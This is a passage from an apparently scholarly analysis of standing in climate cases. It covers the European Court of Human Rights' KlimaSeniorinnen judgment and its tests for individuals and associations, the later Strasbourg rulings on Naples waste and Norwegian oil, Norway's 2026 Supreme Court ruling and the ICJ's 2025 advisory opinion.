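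People who sue over future harm to themselves can only challenge harm expected within their own lifetimes. The young Colombians could sue over harm in the 2070s because they expected to be alive then. Nobody now living could claim that a danger arising only in 2150 would restrict their freedom or damage their health. Germany would still have its objective duty to the people of that time, but no one could go to court solely to enforce it. In the Philippines, by contrast, the 2010 rules would let any citizen bring the case.

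## KlimaSeniorinnen: four women turned away and their association admitted, 2016 to 2024

The Swiss claimants were women in their seventies and eighties who complained about heat that was already making some of them ill, whereas the young claimants in Germany and South Korea relied on the decades they still had to live. The women's association, Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz ("Senior Women for Climate Protection Switzerland"), won the first judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights found that a state had violated the Convention by doing too little to limit climate change. The court refused to hear the same complaint from four of the association's members.

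### Why the members were older women

More than 1,000 women of pensionable age founded the association in 2016. Wewerinke-Singh (2025), in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, explains that they wanted to represent elderly women, whom they considered especially exposed because of their age and gender. By the time of the judgment, the association had more than 2,000 members, with an average age of 73.

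The association gave the European Court of Human Rights these figures for extra deaths in hot Swiss summers:

- 2003: almost 1,000 in June and August, 80% of them people over 75
- 2015: about 800, with the steepest rise in risk among people aged 75 to 84
- August 2018: 185, nearly 90% of them older women
- 2019: 521, of whom 448 were 85 or older

In the summer of 2022, 1,700 more people over 65 died than statisticians had expected, though researchers had not fully established why. Age is a more consistent risk factor than sex in the figures, but the UN's climate panel lists both older adults and women among those at highest risk from heat. The Swiss government did not dispute the data.

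Limiting membership to this group also gave the association a possible way to meet a Swiss procedural requirement. Under section 25a of the Federal Administrative Procedure Act, people can demand a formal ruling on an official act or omission that affects their rights if they have an "interest worthy of protection". To exclude the *actio popularis*, the Swiss courts require the matter to affect applicants differently from the general population. A group open to everyone would have struggled to meet this condition, whereas older women could argue that they were much more likely than other people to die in heatwaves.

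### Three Swiss refusals

On 25 November 2016 the association and four of its members asked the Swiss government and three federal bodies to cut emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020, the figure a Dutch court had set in *Urgenda* the year before. They also asked for a cut of at least 50% by 2030 and proper enforcement of the 20% target for 2020 already in Swiss law.

The environment department rejected the request in April 2017 because it thought the women were seeking general rules to reduce emissions worldwide, not protection of their own legal position.

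In November 2018 the Federal Administrative Court dismissed their appeal because climate change would harm the whole country. It listed heat stress in cities, dehydration in infants, diseases carried to new areas by ticks and mosquitoes, damage to farming and winter tourism, and rocks loosened by thawing permafrost. The judges concluded that women over 75 had no closer connection to the dispute than anyone else. But the list shows only that many groups have something to lose, not that a ski resort without snow faces the same danger as an 80-year-old with heart disease.

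Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court gave a different reason in May 2020. It reasoned that, at the current rate of 0.2°C per decade, global warming would reach 1.5°C in about 2040 (likely between 2030 and 2052) and the Paris Agreement's limit of "well below 2°C" later still. The court concluded that some time was left to prevent dangerous warming, and that the government's omissions did not yet affect the women's rights with "sufficient intensity". It added that the women should pursue their aims by political means.

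This reasoning conflates the date when the world crosses a limit with the date by which emissions must fall to prevent that. It also barely addresses the women's complaint, since the youngest of the four would be 98 in 2040 and the heatwaves they described had already happened.

Both Swiss courts considered only the four women and left open whether the association could sue. That omission later counted heavily against Switzerland.

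### The two tests of 9 April 2024

The women and the association applied to the European Court of Human Rights in November 2020. A Grand Chamber of 17 judges, the court's largest formation, heard the case in March 2023. It ruled on 9 April 2024, the same day it decided two other climate cases.

The European Court of Human Rights set one test for individuals and another for associations because it saw risks in recognising either too many victims or too few. If it recognised too many, anyone could use the court to change general climate policy, which would disturb the separation of powers within each country. But even obvious government failures might escape review if it recognised too few, and the people with most to lose from climate change have little influence over today's decisions.

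Under paragraphs 487 and 488 of the judgment, individuals must show that the state's failure to combat climate change affects them personally and directly. This requires two things:

- High-intensity exposure to the adverse effects of climate change. The harm or risk that the government's action or inaction creates for the applicant must be significant in level and severity.
- A pressing need for individual protection, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate.

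The judges called this threshold "especially high". They consider local conditions, the applicant's particular vulnerability, how likely, distant, large and lasting the effects are, and whether the risk is local or general. The test applies to complaints about general failures to prevent harm. The court's ordinary rules still apply to people who have already suffered a specific loss, such as a flooded home.

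An association must meet three conditions under paragraph 502:

1. It is lawfully established in the country concerned or has standing to act there.
2. Its statutes commit it to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people in that country. Climate change may be its only concern or one of several.
3. It is genuinely qualified and representative to act for members or other people in the country who face specific threats or harm from climate change to their lives, health or well-being.

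The court also looks at whether the association is non-profit, what it does, who belongs to it and how openly it is run. Admitting it must serve "the proper administration of justice". But the people it represents do not have to meet the test for individuals, so an association can win a case that none of its members could have brought.

### What the four women could prove

The individual applicants submitted written statements and medical certificates:

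- Ruth Schaub, born in 1931, wore a pacemaker. She collapsed in a doctor's waiting room on a hot day in August 2015, and went to hospital once after collapsing in a heatwave. She later adapted by shopping earlier and getting fresh air at night. She died during the proceedings, and her son continued the case.
- Marie-Eve Volkoff Peschon, born in 1937, had cardiovascular disease. On very hot days she stayed at home with the blinds down and the air conditioning on, and adjusted her medication to her blood pressure. A doctor certified that her condition and medication were incompatible with heatwaves.
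- Bruna Molinari, born in 1941, had asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which restricted her movements in hot weather. Her doctor thought it highly probable that there was a link between her worsening health and heatwaves caused by climate change.
- Marie Budry, born in 1942, said that heatwaves took away all her energy. She had a certificate for asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat.

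The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the four women belonged to a particularly vulnerable group, but held that this was not enough for victim status. It considered the first three together and found that heatwaves may have reduced their quality of life, but that none had a critical condition that would get worse despite Switzerland's adaptation measures and her own reasonable precautions. They had therefore not shown a pressing need for individual protection, either then or in the future.

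Budry's evidence was weaker. Her statement described only what any older woman might feel in a heatwave, and the judges could not connect her asthma with her complaint.

The women's precautions showed how much the heat disrupted their lives, but also suggested that they could cope with it. The Court did not explain why Schaub's collapses or Molinari's medical certificate fell short, or give an example of an illness that would have been serious enough. Future applicants therefore know that the standard is high, but not what would meet it.

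The four women were identifiable and described illness in past summers. They lost because the judges did not think the harm was severe enough, or the need for protection pressing enough.

### Why the association could act for them

The judges gave practical reasons for admitting associations. Climate cases are expensive and technically difficult, and their outcome affects many people besides the claimant. An association can also speak for people who have little say in current politics. The court carried out a survey for the case and found that environmental associations could, at least in theory, bring a climate case in most member states.

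The European Court of Human Rights thought this did not amount to an *actio popularis* because an association must represent people whose own rights are at stake and cannot complain in the abstract that living conditions are getting worse. The three conditions are meant to exclude organisations with no real connection to the people they claim to represent.

KlimaSeniorinnen easily met the conditions. It was a lawful non-profit whose statutes provided for legal action on behalf of its members, and heatwaves threatened those members. The judges added that the four women had been unable to get a hearing in Switzerland, so letting the association proceed served the administration of justice.

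Greenpeace Switzerland's *Victory for Swiss Senior Women for Climate Protection* reported that the court had given the association victim status, which is true only of the complaint it brought on its own behalf about access to a court. In the complaint about climate policy, it had standing only as a representative, since an association cannot suffer from heat.

The safeguard is weaker than the court's language suggests, because the conditions mainly concern the quality of the organisation and place almost no limit on what harm qualifies. Since climate change affects everyone to some degree, a well-run association with suitable statutes should rarely struggle to find people to represent.

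### What Switzerland had failed to do

The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 entitles people to effective state protection when climate change seriously threatens their lives, their health or how well they live. The positive obligation that follows is to adopt and apply rules capable of limiting those effects. Each state must aim for net zero emissions within about three decades. The court examines whether the authorities have:

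1. set a date for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget for the period until then, or an equivalent limit on future emissions;
2. set interim targets capable of meeting the overall goal;
3. produced evidence that they are meeting those targets;
4. kept the targets up to date with the best available evidence;
5. acted in good time and consistently.

A state has little discretion about whether to pursue these aims but a wide choice of means. The court assesses compliance as a whole, so a failure on one point does not necessarily put the state in breach.

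Switzerland's climate policy failed in several ways. Its law required a 20% cut in emissions by 2020, although the government had noted in 2009 that industrialised countries needed to cut by 25 to 40%. Between 2013 and 2020 emissions averaged only about 11% below the 1990 level. Voters rejected a new law in a referendum in June 2021, and parliament then set targets only up to 2024. A later Climate Act set targets from 2031, leaving 2025 to 2030 without any.

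Switzerland had also not calculated a carbon budget. The association estimated that, for a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, an equal per-person share of the remaining global budget would allow the country to emit 440 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. Even if Switzerland cut emissions by 34% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, it would use up this budget by about 2034. The government answered that there was no established method for calculating a national budget. The judges were not persuaded and cited the German Constitutional Court, which had rejected a similar argument.

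The Swiss government also argued that the country's emissions were too small to make a difference. The European Court of Human Rights replied that applicants do not have to prove that the harm would have been avoided if the state had acted. They only have to show that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". This test is easier to satisfy than the American requirement of redressability, as two judges understood it in *Juliana*.

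The Grand Chamber also found a violation of Article 6, the right of access to a court. Article 6 does not give anyone the right to have a court order new legislation, so most of the association's Swiss claim fell outside it. But the association had also complained that the authorities were not carrying out existing law, and the Swiss courts had not seriously examined that complaint. The Grand Chamber rejected the Federal Supreme Court's view that there was still some time to act, because the Swiss judges had not sufficiently examined the scientific evidence.

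Here the court relaxed the test on which the neighbours of Swiss nuclear plants had lost. If harm is "real and highly probable (or virtually certain)" unless the state acts, a court should not refuse a hearing only because the harm is not strictly imminent. This helps people who face steadily rising temperatures more than it would help the villagers at Mühleberg, who feared an accident that might never happen.

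The four women did not benefit from this change. The court held that better enforcement of existing Swiss law would not have had sufficiently certain and imminent effects on their own rights. The judges voted as follows:

| Question | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Could the four women complain under Articles 2 and 8? | No | 17–0 |
| Could the association complain under Article 8? | Yes | 16–1 |
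| Did Switzerland violate Article 8? | Yes | 16–1 |
| Did Article 6 cover the association's claim? | Yes | 16–1 |
| Did Article 6 cover the women's claim? | No | 16–1 |
| Did Switzerland violate Article 6? | Yes | 17–0 |

The judges unanimously declined to decide whether Article 2, the right to life, also applied to the association's complaint. They thought it "more questionable" whether the Swiss failures had the life-threatening consequences that Article 2 requires.

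The association had not asked for damages, and the court awarded it €80,000 in costs. Unlike *Urgenda*, which prescribed a percentage cut in emissions, the judgment leaves Switzerland to choose its measures. It does so under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states.

### People alive now and people not yet born

Under its statutes, the association acts for future generations as well as for its members. The European Court of Human Rights did not treat future generations as holders of Convention rights. States owe their legal obligations to people who are alive and within their jurisdiction at a given time.

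Future people still influenced the judges' reasoning. They will bear a growing share of the damage and cannot vote, so politicians may favour short-term interests over theirs. The judges thought this made it more justifiable for courts to review climate policy, and it was one reason they admitted associations. The court also held that states must set interim targets and act immediately "to avoid a disproportionate burden on future generations".

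The judgment also refers to people "whose enjoyment of Convention rights may be severely and irreversibly affected in the future". This certainly covers a child now living in Switzerland, who may suffer most of the harm in old age. But when read with the statement about people currently alive, it does not clearly cover anyone born later. The judgment's position is therefore close to the German Constitutional Court's in 2021.

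### Judge Eicke's dissent

Judge Tim Eicke, the only judge to oppose the finding under Article 8, thought the majority had "tried to run before it could walk". He agreed with his colleagues about the science and the urgency but disagreed about what the court could legitimately do.

His first objection was to the association's standing. Article 34 allows an organisation to apply if it claims to be a victim itself, but does not provide for organisations that represent people who are not victims. Eicke accepted that judges could make exceptions when important rights would otherwise go unprotected, as they had for the Romanian organisation in 2014. He was willing to consider one for climate change because he doubted that any individual could meet the usual test in a complaint about a state's failure to cut emissions.

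The majority, however, had rejected the four women because their evidence was insufficient, which implied that someone with better evidence could succeed. Eicke argued that this left no gap for associations to fill, and that the court should have waited for a stronger applicant. He called the combination of a strict test for individuals and a new right for associations "the worst of both worlds".

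He also thought the majority had created the *actio popularis* it claimed to exclude. An association may act for affected people who are not its members, and those people need not be victims. The majority itself said climate change may affect everyone, so little separates such a complaint from one in the public interest.

The new rule also causes a practical difficulty, because applicants must normally try their national courts before coming to Strasbourg, and some countries do not let associations sue. Eicke feared that those countries would have to change their laws, or that the Strasbourg court would have to examine complex scientific evidence that no national judge had considered. He found it odd that the majority had used the women's lack of a hearing in Switzerland as a reason to admit the association, when it could have treated that lack as the main violation.

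On the substance, Eicke argued that the majority had invented a right. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had repeatedly proposed adding a right to a healthy environment to the Convention, but governments had never agreed. The Paris Agreement had also deliberately replaced binding national reductions with targets that each state sets for itself. He thought judges could not use interpretation to impose obligations that states had chosen not to accept. He was particularly uneasy that the majority had criticised Switzerland for a gap in its law that had followed a popular vote.

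Eicke doubted that the court could do the work it had taken on. Switzerland's latest report under the UN climate treaties ran to 297 pages, and 21 experts in six fields had reviewed an earlier submission. The Strasbourg court has no comparable staff. He predicted that governments would spend time defending lawsuits instead of cutting emissions, and that the judgment would give people false hope.

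The majority can partly answer the point about expertise, because it did not have to review hundreds of pages of data to see that Swiss law contained no targets for 2025 to 2030. Eicke's warning has more force for a later case about whether existing targets are ambitious enough, which would be harder to decide. His criticism of the standing rules is stronger. The majority had justified them by the cost and complexity of climate cases and the need to give under-represented people a voice. Eicke replied that cost and complexity might be a reason to let associations act for individual victims, as a lawyer would, but not to let them sue when their members are not victims.

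Unlike the majority, Eicke would have found that Switzerland had denied the four women access to a court and perhaps, "at a push", a procedural violation of Article 8. The Swiss government had not disputed the women's victim status under Article 6, and the majority had accepted that the association's dispute was sufficiently linked to its members' rights. Eicke could not see how the same dispute could be too remote from the rights of the members. Those findings would have given the women a hearing in the Swiss courts without settling what climate policy the Convention requires.

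### Two cases dismissed the same day

In a much broader case, *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, six young people from Portugal argued that the climate policies of 33 European states violated their rights to life, private life and freedom from discrimination. The same 17 judges declared the whole application inadmissible, for reasons that did not depend on whether climate change had harmed the applicants.

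Under Article 1 of the Convention, a state owes its obligations to people within its jurisdiction, which normally means its territory. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that only Portugal owed the applicants obligations, because they all lived there. The applicants argued that "exceptional circumstances" should extend the jurisdiction of the other 32 states. The judges rejected this because emissions from any country contribute to harm everywhere, and jurisdiction on that basis would have no clear limit.

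Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* notes that the ruling followed existing case law, and that a different ruling could have brought climate complaints to Strasbourg from all over the world. It disputes that the result was inevitable, since the Grand Chamber does not usually hear cases that are bound to fail.

The complaint against Portugal failed because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts, as University College Cork's *Agostinho v Portugal* explains. Portugal's constitution contains an enforceable right to a healthy environment, and according to Wewerinke-Singh the judges saw no special reason to excuse the applicants from using the domestic courts. The applicants could have brought a new case against Portugal there, but they could not pursue the other states in Strasbourg. The Swiss women, by contrast, had spent more than three years pursuing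 their case in Switzerland before applying to Strasbourg.

Victim status did decide the third case, *Carême v. France*. Damien Carême, a former mayor of Grande-Synthe, complained that France's weak climate policy threatened his private and family life. He had since moved away, and the judges found that he had not shown how the alleged danger to Grande-Synthe still affected him personally.

He told the Grand Chamber that he had asthma, which made him more vulnerable to climate change. He had not mentioned this in his original application, so the judges treated it as a new complaint and did not consider it. Wewerinke-Singh, an outside intervener in the Swiss case, regards it as an open question whether the asthma could have changed the result. Molinari's experience suggests that qualifying as a victim because of asthma would have been difficult. She had raised hers from the beginning, with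 a doctor's opinion linking her worsening health to the heat, and still did not qualify.

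## How Strasbourg has applied its tests, and the case against them, 2024 to 2026

In January 2025, nine months after the Swiss judgment, the European Court of Human Rights decided a case about toxic waste near Naples. It admitted individuals who had not shown that they were ill and refused the associations. In October 2025, in a case about Norwegian oil, it admitted associations and refused individuals, as it had in the Swiss case.

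### Toxic waste near Naples

*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* concerned 90 municipalities in Campania, home to about 2.9 million people. People had illegally dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste there on a large scale for many years. Residents and associations complained that the Italian state had not dealt with the problem properly.

*Victim or not?* (Dabrowska, 2025) explains that the residents had to prove only that they lived in an area the authorities had designated as polluted. The court found an "imminent risk" to their lives without requiring proof that the waste had reached each of them or made them ill. It then found a violation of Article 2, the right to life, for the first time in a case of large-scale pollution.

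The associations failed because only human beings can lose their life or health. The Strasbourg judges had made an exception for the Swiss association, but they now limited it to climate change. According to Kınık, in *The ECtHR’s Take on Victim Status and its Recent Climate Change Cases*, the judges justified the exception by calling climate change a "common concern for humankind" and citing the need to share its burdens between generations.

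### Whether pollution and climate change are different enough

Local pollution affects a limited area. The Italian authorities had listed the affected municipalities, so a judge could check whether an applicant lived in one of them. No such list exists for climate change, which affects everyone to some degree, and a rule that accepted residence alone would make every European a victim.

But the number of people affected does not explain why the four Swiss women lost. Switzerland has far fewer women over 75 than the polluted part of Campania has residents. The Swiss women also belonged to a group with a documented risk of death, and three of them had medical evidence about heat. The Court accepted membership of the endangered group as enough in the Campania case but required more from the Swiss women.

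The refusal of the Italian associations is easier to defend in practice, because residents could bring the complaint themselves. The court's stated reason is weaker. Judge Krenc, who agreed with the result, found it difficult to see why urgency, severity and the risk of irreversible damage should count for climate change but not for widespread pollution. Dabrowska, a lawyer at the environmental group ClientEarth, which intervened in both cases, adds that the Aarhus Convention and the national laws cited in the Swiss judgment cover environmental cases in general.

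### Six young Norwegians and two organisations

In 2016 Norway granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth Norway challenged the licences and lost in the country's Supreme Court in December 2020. They then applied to the Strasbourg court with six individuals, born between 1993 and 2001, who were current or former members of the youth organisation.

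The case went to the European Court of Human Rights as *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, and seven judges decided it unanimously on 28 October 2025. By then the oil companies had given up all ten licences. The judges still heard the complaint, because people have a right to information about a planned activity's environmental effects so that they can avoid a danger, and that right applies whether or not the danger later occurs.

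The Strasbourg judges were also generous about causation. In Norway nobody can extract oil without exploring first, and the judges held that the later steps did not break the causal chain, even though exploration does not always lead to production and extraction requires further permits. A US appeals court took nearly the opposite approach in *Genesis B.*, where it called a series of future regulatory decisions speculative.

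The six individuals still failed. Three identified as Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, and described threats to their communities' way of life:

- Rain had fallen on snow and frozen, so that reindeer could not reach the lichen they eat in winter.
- The Tana River had closed to salmon fishing.
- Cod were moving farther north as the sea warmed.

The court accepted that climate change threatens Sámi culture but could not conclude that the hardship to these three people was of "high intensity".

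Most of the six also described effects on their mental health or life choices. One reported episodes of depression and climate anxiety and had periodically missed school. None supplied a medical certificate. The judges found nothing beyond what "any young person living in Norway" with some awareness of climate change might experience.

This evidence was weaker than the Swiss women's. All six applicants lived in Oslo, and the Sámi among them did not describe losing a herd or a catch of their own. The ruling therefore does not settle whether a working reindeer herder could qualify as a victim.

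The court allowed both organisations to bring the case. Young Friends of the Earth had 5,224 full members aged 13 to 25. Greenpeace Nordic is not a membership organisation, but it had 17,493 supporters and donors in Norway at the end of 2023, and the judges accepted that it also acted for other affected people. They described the two groups as acting in the interest of "the general public and of future generations", which is hard to distinguish from an *actio popularis*.

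### A new duty, and no violation

*Greenpeace Nordic* was about how a state makes a decision, whereas the Swiss case was about how far a state must cut emissions. The European Court of Human Rights held that before a government authorises a petroleum project, Article 8 requires:

1. an environmental impact assessment that estimates the project's greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the oil and gas abroad;
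2. an official assessment of whether the project is compatible with the state's duties to act against climate change;
3. informed public consultation while all options are still open.

Norway had not done all this before it granted the licences. The judges agreed that the process was "not fully comprehensive" but found no violation, because the government could correct the omissions before it approved a plan to develop a field and begin production.

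The judges had evidence that this safeguard did not always work. The ministry had apparently approved several projects without assessing the emissions from burning the fuel, and the judges warned that widespread waivers could defeat the purpose of the assessment. But they relied on three reassurances. Norway's Supreme Court had said in 2020 that the authorities must refuse a plan if climate considerations require it. The EFTA Court, which interprets European economic law for Norway, had held in May 2025 that national courts must remove the unlawful consequences of a missing assessment. The government had also promised to assess these emissions in future.

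The Norwegian Grandparents' Climate Campaign had told the court that the ministry was still approving fields without such assessments despite that promise. Anna Lumerding and Melanie Maurer, in Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Rights in Climate Cases Before the ECtHR* (2026), also see a conflict between requiring consultation while all options are open and accepting an assessment made after the main political and economic commitments.

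The applicants' complaint of discrimination against young people and the Sámi failed because nobody had raised it in the Norwegian courts. The judgment of the European Court of Human Rights became final on 28 January 2026.

### Norway's approvals fall by one vote

The safeguard was soon tested in litigation over three North Sea developments, Breidablikk, Tyrving and Yggdrasil. Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth challenged the approvals in June 2023, with no individual claimants. According to the Borgarting Court of Appeal's *Judgment and injunction order of 14 November 2025* (2025), Tyrving's operator finished an impact assessment in March 2022 that left out emissions from burning the fuel, and the ministry approved the field in June 2023.

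The organisations won in the district court and again on appeal. In August and December 2024, while the case was under way, the ministry reconsidered the approvals and decided not to reverse them. According to the law firm Schjødt's account of the appeal ruling, *Norwegian court invalidates PDO approvals over climate assessment*, the judges found these later decisions invalid too, because the ministry had still not properly assessed the climate effects.

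Norway's Supreme Court (Høyesterett) upheld the result on 13 November 2026. According to the court's summary, *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026), all eleven judges agreed that the EU directive on environmental impact assessment, which Norway has incorporated into its law, requires the state to assess emissions from burning the oil and gas before it approves a field. The assessment must also estimate the effect of those emissions on global temperature.

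The judges split six to five over whether the assessment must consider a field's emissions together with those of all existing and approved projects on the Norwegian shelf. The majority held that it must. The ministry's 2024 reconsideration had covered the emissions of the three developments but not this total, so the approvals were invalid. The five dissenting judges thought the reconsideration had corrected the original mistakes.

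The organisations did not win everything they asked for. The state does not have to describe the particular damage the extra warming would cause, or compare a field's emissions with the remaining carbon budget. The political scientist Fergus Green sees both advances and setbacks for impact assessment in the judgment (*Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, 2026).

The ruling rested on procedure, not on a finding that the oil fields violated anyone's rights. Before the hearing, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Klimasøksmålet om tre oljefelt i Nordsjøen starter i Høyesterett* reported that the organisations had also relied on petroleum law and the Constitution. According to the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2025-677-A* (2025), an earlier decision in the same dispute, in the first judgment the district court had used Article 112 of the Constitution, which protects the right to a healthy environment,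 to help interpret the petroleum rules.

Strasbourg's reasoning may also have influenced Norway's Supreme Court, Høyesterett. The Norwegian court held unanimously that the authorities must consider whether a project is compatible with national and international duties to prevent harm from climate change, which closely matches the second requirement in *Greenpeace Nordic*.

The immediate effect was small. The oil companies were not parties to the case, so their permits did not automatically lapse, though the ministry must reconsider them. Breidablikk and Tyrving were already producing, and Yggdrasil was due to start in 2027 (Drugmand, 2026, *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*). Future projects may face more difficulty. Christina Voigt, a law professor in Oslo, said it was now an open question whether the state would approve new fields (Tveitdal, 2026, *Jussprofessor*).

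The Norwegian organisations had challenged particular decisions that would lead to large emissions, as the American youth plaintiffs have only recently begun to do. The organisations also did not need to find a victim, because Norwegian law let them sue in their own names.

### Switzerland says it already complies

In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament adopted declarations accusing the Strasbourg court of judicial activism in its judgment that year and saying that Switzerland need take no further action. In August the government said that the country already met the judgment's climate requirements, relying largely on a revised carbon dioxide law that covers 2025 to 2030 and so fills the gap the court had criticised. Parliament had passed this law in March 2024, before the judgment, so it was not a response to the ruling. The government also opposed a wider right for associations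 to sue.

The Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, examined the case in March 2025 and kept it open. It asked Switzerland to show how it had decided that its emission limits were sufficient, through a carbon budget or some other calculation. Judge Eicke had doubted that the Strasbourg system could handle this kind of technical question.

### The case against the test for individuals

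Kınık argues that the threshold for individuals is almost impossible to meet. In both climate judgments, Kınık says, the court accepted that some groups are especially vulnerable, but applicants from those groups must then show that they are even worse off than the other members. The test the court set out in 2024 does not require this comparison, because it covers only the severity of the harm and the need for protection. But the way the court applied the test supports Kınık. The court compared one Swiss woman with older women in general, and the six Norwegians with any young person who knew about climate change.

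Such a comparison is difficult to win because scientists mostly measure the effects of climate change on populations. A doctor can certify that a patient has asthma but will struggle to say how much greenhouse gas emissions contributed to an attack. A resident of Campania with cancer would have similar difficulty showing how much the waste contributed to the disease, but the court did not ask for proof of individual illness in that case.

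Under the test, vulnerability to future harm also counts only in exceptional cases. The Norwegian applicants complained that climate change would affect them "over their entire lifetime", but the judges focused on their present health and on whether they could adapt. Most of the harm young people face from climate change lies in the future, so this rule excludes the typical young applicant.

Lumerding and Maurer also object that the ban on the *actio popularis* did not require such a strict test. A woman who falls ill in a heatwave is complaining about her own illness, even if a ruling in her favour would help millions of others. The court's earlier case law did not require victims to be affected differently from other people, and it did not treat the prospect of many similar cases as decisive.

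This objection is persuasive. The test also does not keep judges out of climate policy, because a win by an association changes policy as much as a win by an individual would. Refusing the four women did not protect Swiss democracy from the judgment their association won.

### What can be said for it

Lumerding and Maurer suspect that the court's real concern was its workload. It assigned 31,800 applications to judges in 2025. If every member of the Swiss association had qualified as a victim, the court could have received more than 2,000 applications about the same policy instead of one. They accept that workload matters to the court but object to building it into the definition of a victim. The court has other ways to manage repetitive cases, such as deciding one and suspending the rest.

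Subsidiarity, the principle that national authorities should deal with a complaint first, gives the court a better reason for caution. The Norwegian courts had never examined the personal circumstances of the six young people, so the Strasbourg judges would have been the first to do so. Norway's later ruling also shows the value of leaving details to national judges. Strasbourg set out in general terms what an assessment must contain, and eleven Norwegian judges then worked out whether it had to include emissions from other fields.

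Associations can also sustain a complicated case better than individuals can. Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth spent ten years on their two lawsuits, which went through every level of the Norwegian courts and involved two international courts. Few individuals could afford that, and most young applicants would no longer be young by the end.

These are good reasons to let associations bring cases, but they justify a strict test for individuals only if a suitable association is available. Lumerding and Maurer warn that there will not always be one where governments restrict or dissolve campaign groups.

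A suitable association may be hard to find even in a democracy. In *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*, several individuals applied together with Global 2000, the country's largest environmental organisation. The court declared the application inadmissible. It quickly rejected the individuals' victim status. It did not decide whether Global 2000 had standing, but doubted whether the organisation existed to defend human rights against climate threats and whether it was representative enough.

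Those doubts are hard to reconcile with *Greenpeace Nordic*. Unlike Global 2000, Greenpeace Nordic has no members, and its stated purpose, to "expose global environmental problems" and promote solutions, does not expressly mention human rights. The court still accepted the organisation without difficulty. An association can amend its statutes before it sues, but until the court explains how strictly it will read them, a climate complaint may fail even when both the people affected and a national organisation have joined it.

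## The International Court of Justice opinion: duties stated without a claimant, 2023 to 2026

The European Court of Human Rights had to decide who could complain about climate change before it could say what states must do about it. The International Court of Justice did not have to decide who could complain when it gave its opinion on 23 July 2025, because nobody was suing and the UN General Assembly had asked it for advice on the law.

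### How the question reached The Hague

The request began with a campaign by law students at the University of the South Pacific, as the law firm Hausfeld recounts in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*. The students started in 2019 and persuaded the government of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, to take up their idea. More than 130 countries supported it, and the General Assembly adopted the request without a vote on 29 March 2023. In shortened form, it asked two questions:

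1. What must states do under international law to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, for the sake of other states and of present and future generations?
2. What are the legal consequences for states that have caused significant harm to the climate system, with respect to other states, especially small island states, and to peoples and individuals of present and future generations?

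The students needed a UN body to put these questions to the Court for them. They could not have brought a dispute instead, because only states can. Governments and international organisations sent the Court 91 written statements, including one from Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, and one from OPEC, the organisation of oil exporters.

An advisory opinion is an authoritative account of the law, but it does not bind states the way a judgment binds the parties to a case. In the *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025), the judges explained that they could only identify existing obligations, not anticipate new ones. They also declined to say whether any particular country had broken the law, because that would require separately examining its conduct and the harm it had caused.

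These limits made it easier for the judges to agree. They did not have to assess a claimant's medical certificate or criticise a government's targets, and all fourteen supported every conclusion.

### A duty that begins with a risk

The central duty in the opinion originated in a dispute over fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, that polluted land across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury of this kind in another country. The tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

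The International Court of Justice later developed this principle into a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the environment. Customary law arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and it applies even to countries outside the Paris Agreement. Some governments argued that the duty covered only direct cross-border harm, like the smelter's fumes, and not a cumulative global process. The court disagreed, relying on its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had extended the duty to areas beyond any state's control.

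The duty applies once there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has yet occurred. States must consider how likely the harm is together with how serious it would be, including in the long term. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care they must take. The footnote in *Massachusetts v. EPA* suggests a similar sliding scale, but for deciding whether a plaintiff may sue rather than what a government must do.

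A state does not have to succeed in preventing the harm. It must act with due diligence, which means using all the means at its disposal. For climate change the judges called this standard "stringent". Among other things, a state must:

- adopt laws that bring deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions, and enforce them against companies as well as public bodies;
- seek out the scientific information it needs to judge the danger, as far as its resources allow;
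- use readily available technology that reduces the risk;
- take account of international standards, including some decisions of UN climate conferences;
- assess the climate effects of particularly significant projects;
- notify and consult other countries when a planned activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate.

Rich countries must do more than poor ones, and each country must do more as its economy grows. Limited means do not excuse undue delay.

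In the Bonaire case, the Dutch government objects that a Dutch court derived obligations from conference decisions. According to the International Court of Justice, such a decision can help establish customary law if it reflects what states do and what they believe the law requires, which judges have to check for each decision. The opinion therefore gives the Dutch court's approach some support, but does not show that the court used the right decisions.

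### When the evidence is uncertain

The judges justified the stringent standard on the grounds that the science was strong. Relying on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, they considered the risk to the climate "indisputably established". A government may therefore have to do less about a less certain danger, but it still has to act.

The judges drew on the precautionary approach in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They also agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held in 2011 that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

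"Plausible indications" is a much lower threshold than the applicants faced in *Tauira* or the Swiss nuclear cases. But those applicants were trying to establish their own right to complain, whereas the threshold in the opinion concerns what a government must take seriously. Under that threshold, a government can still ignore a fear that has no coherent explanation, such as the German complaint about the particle collider.

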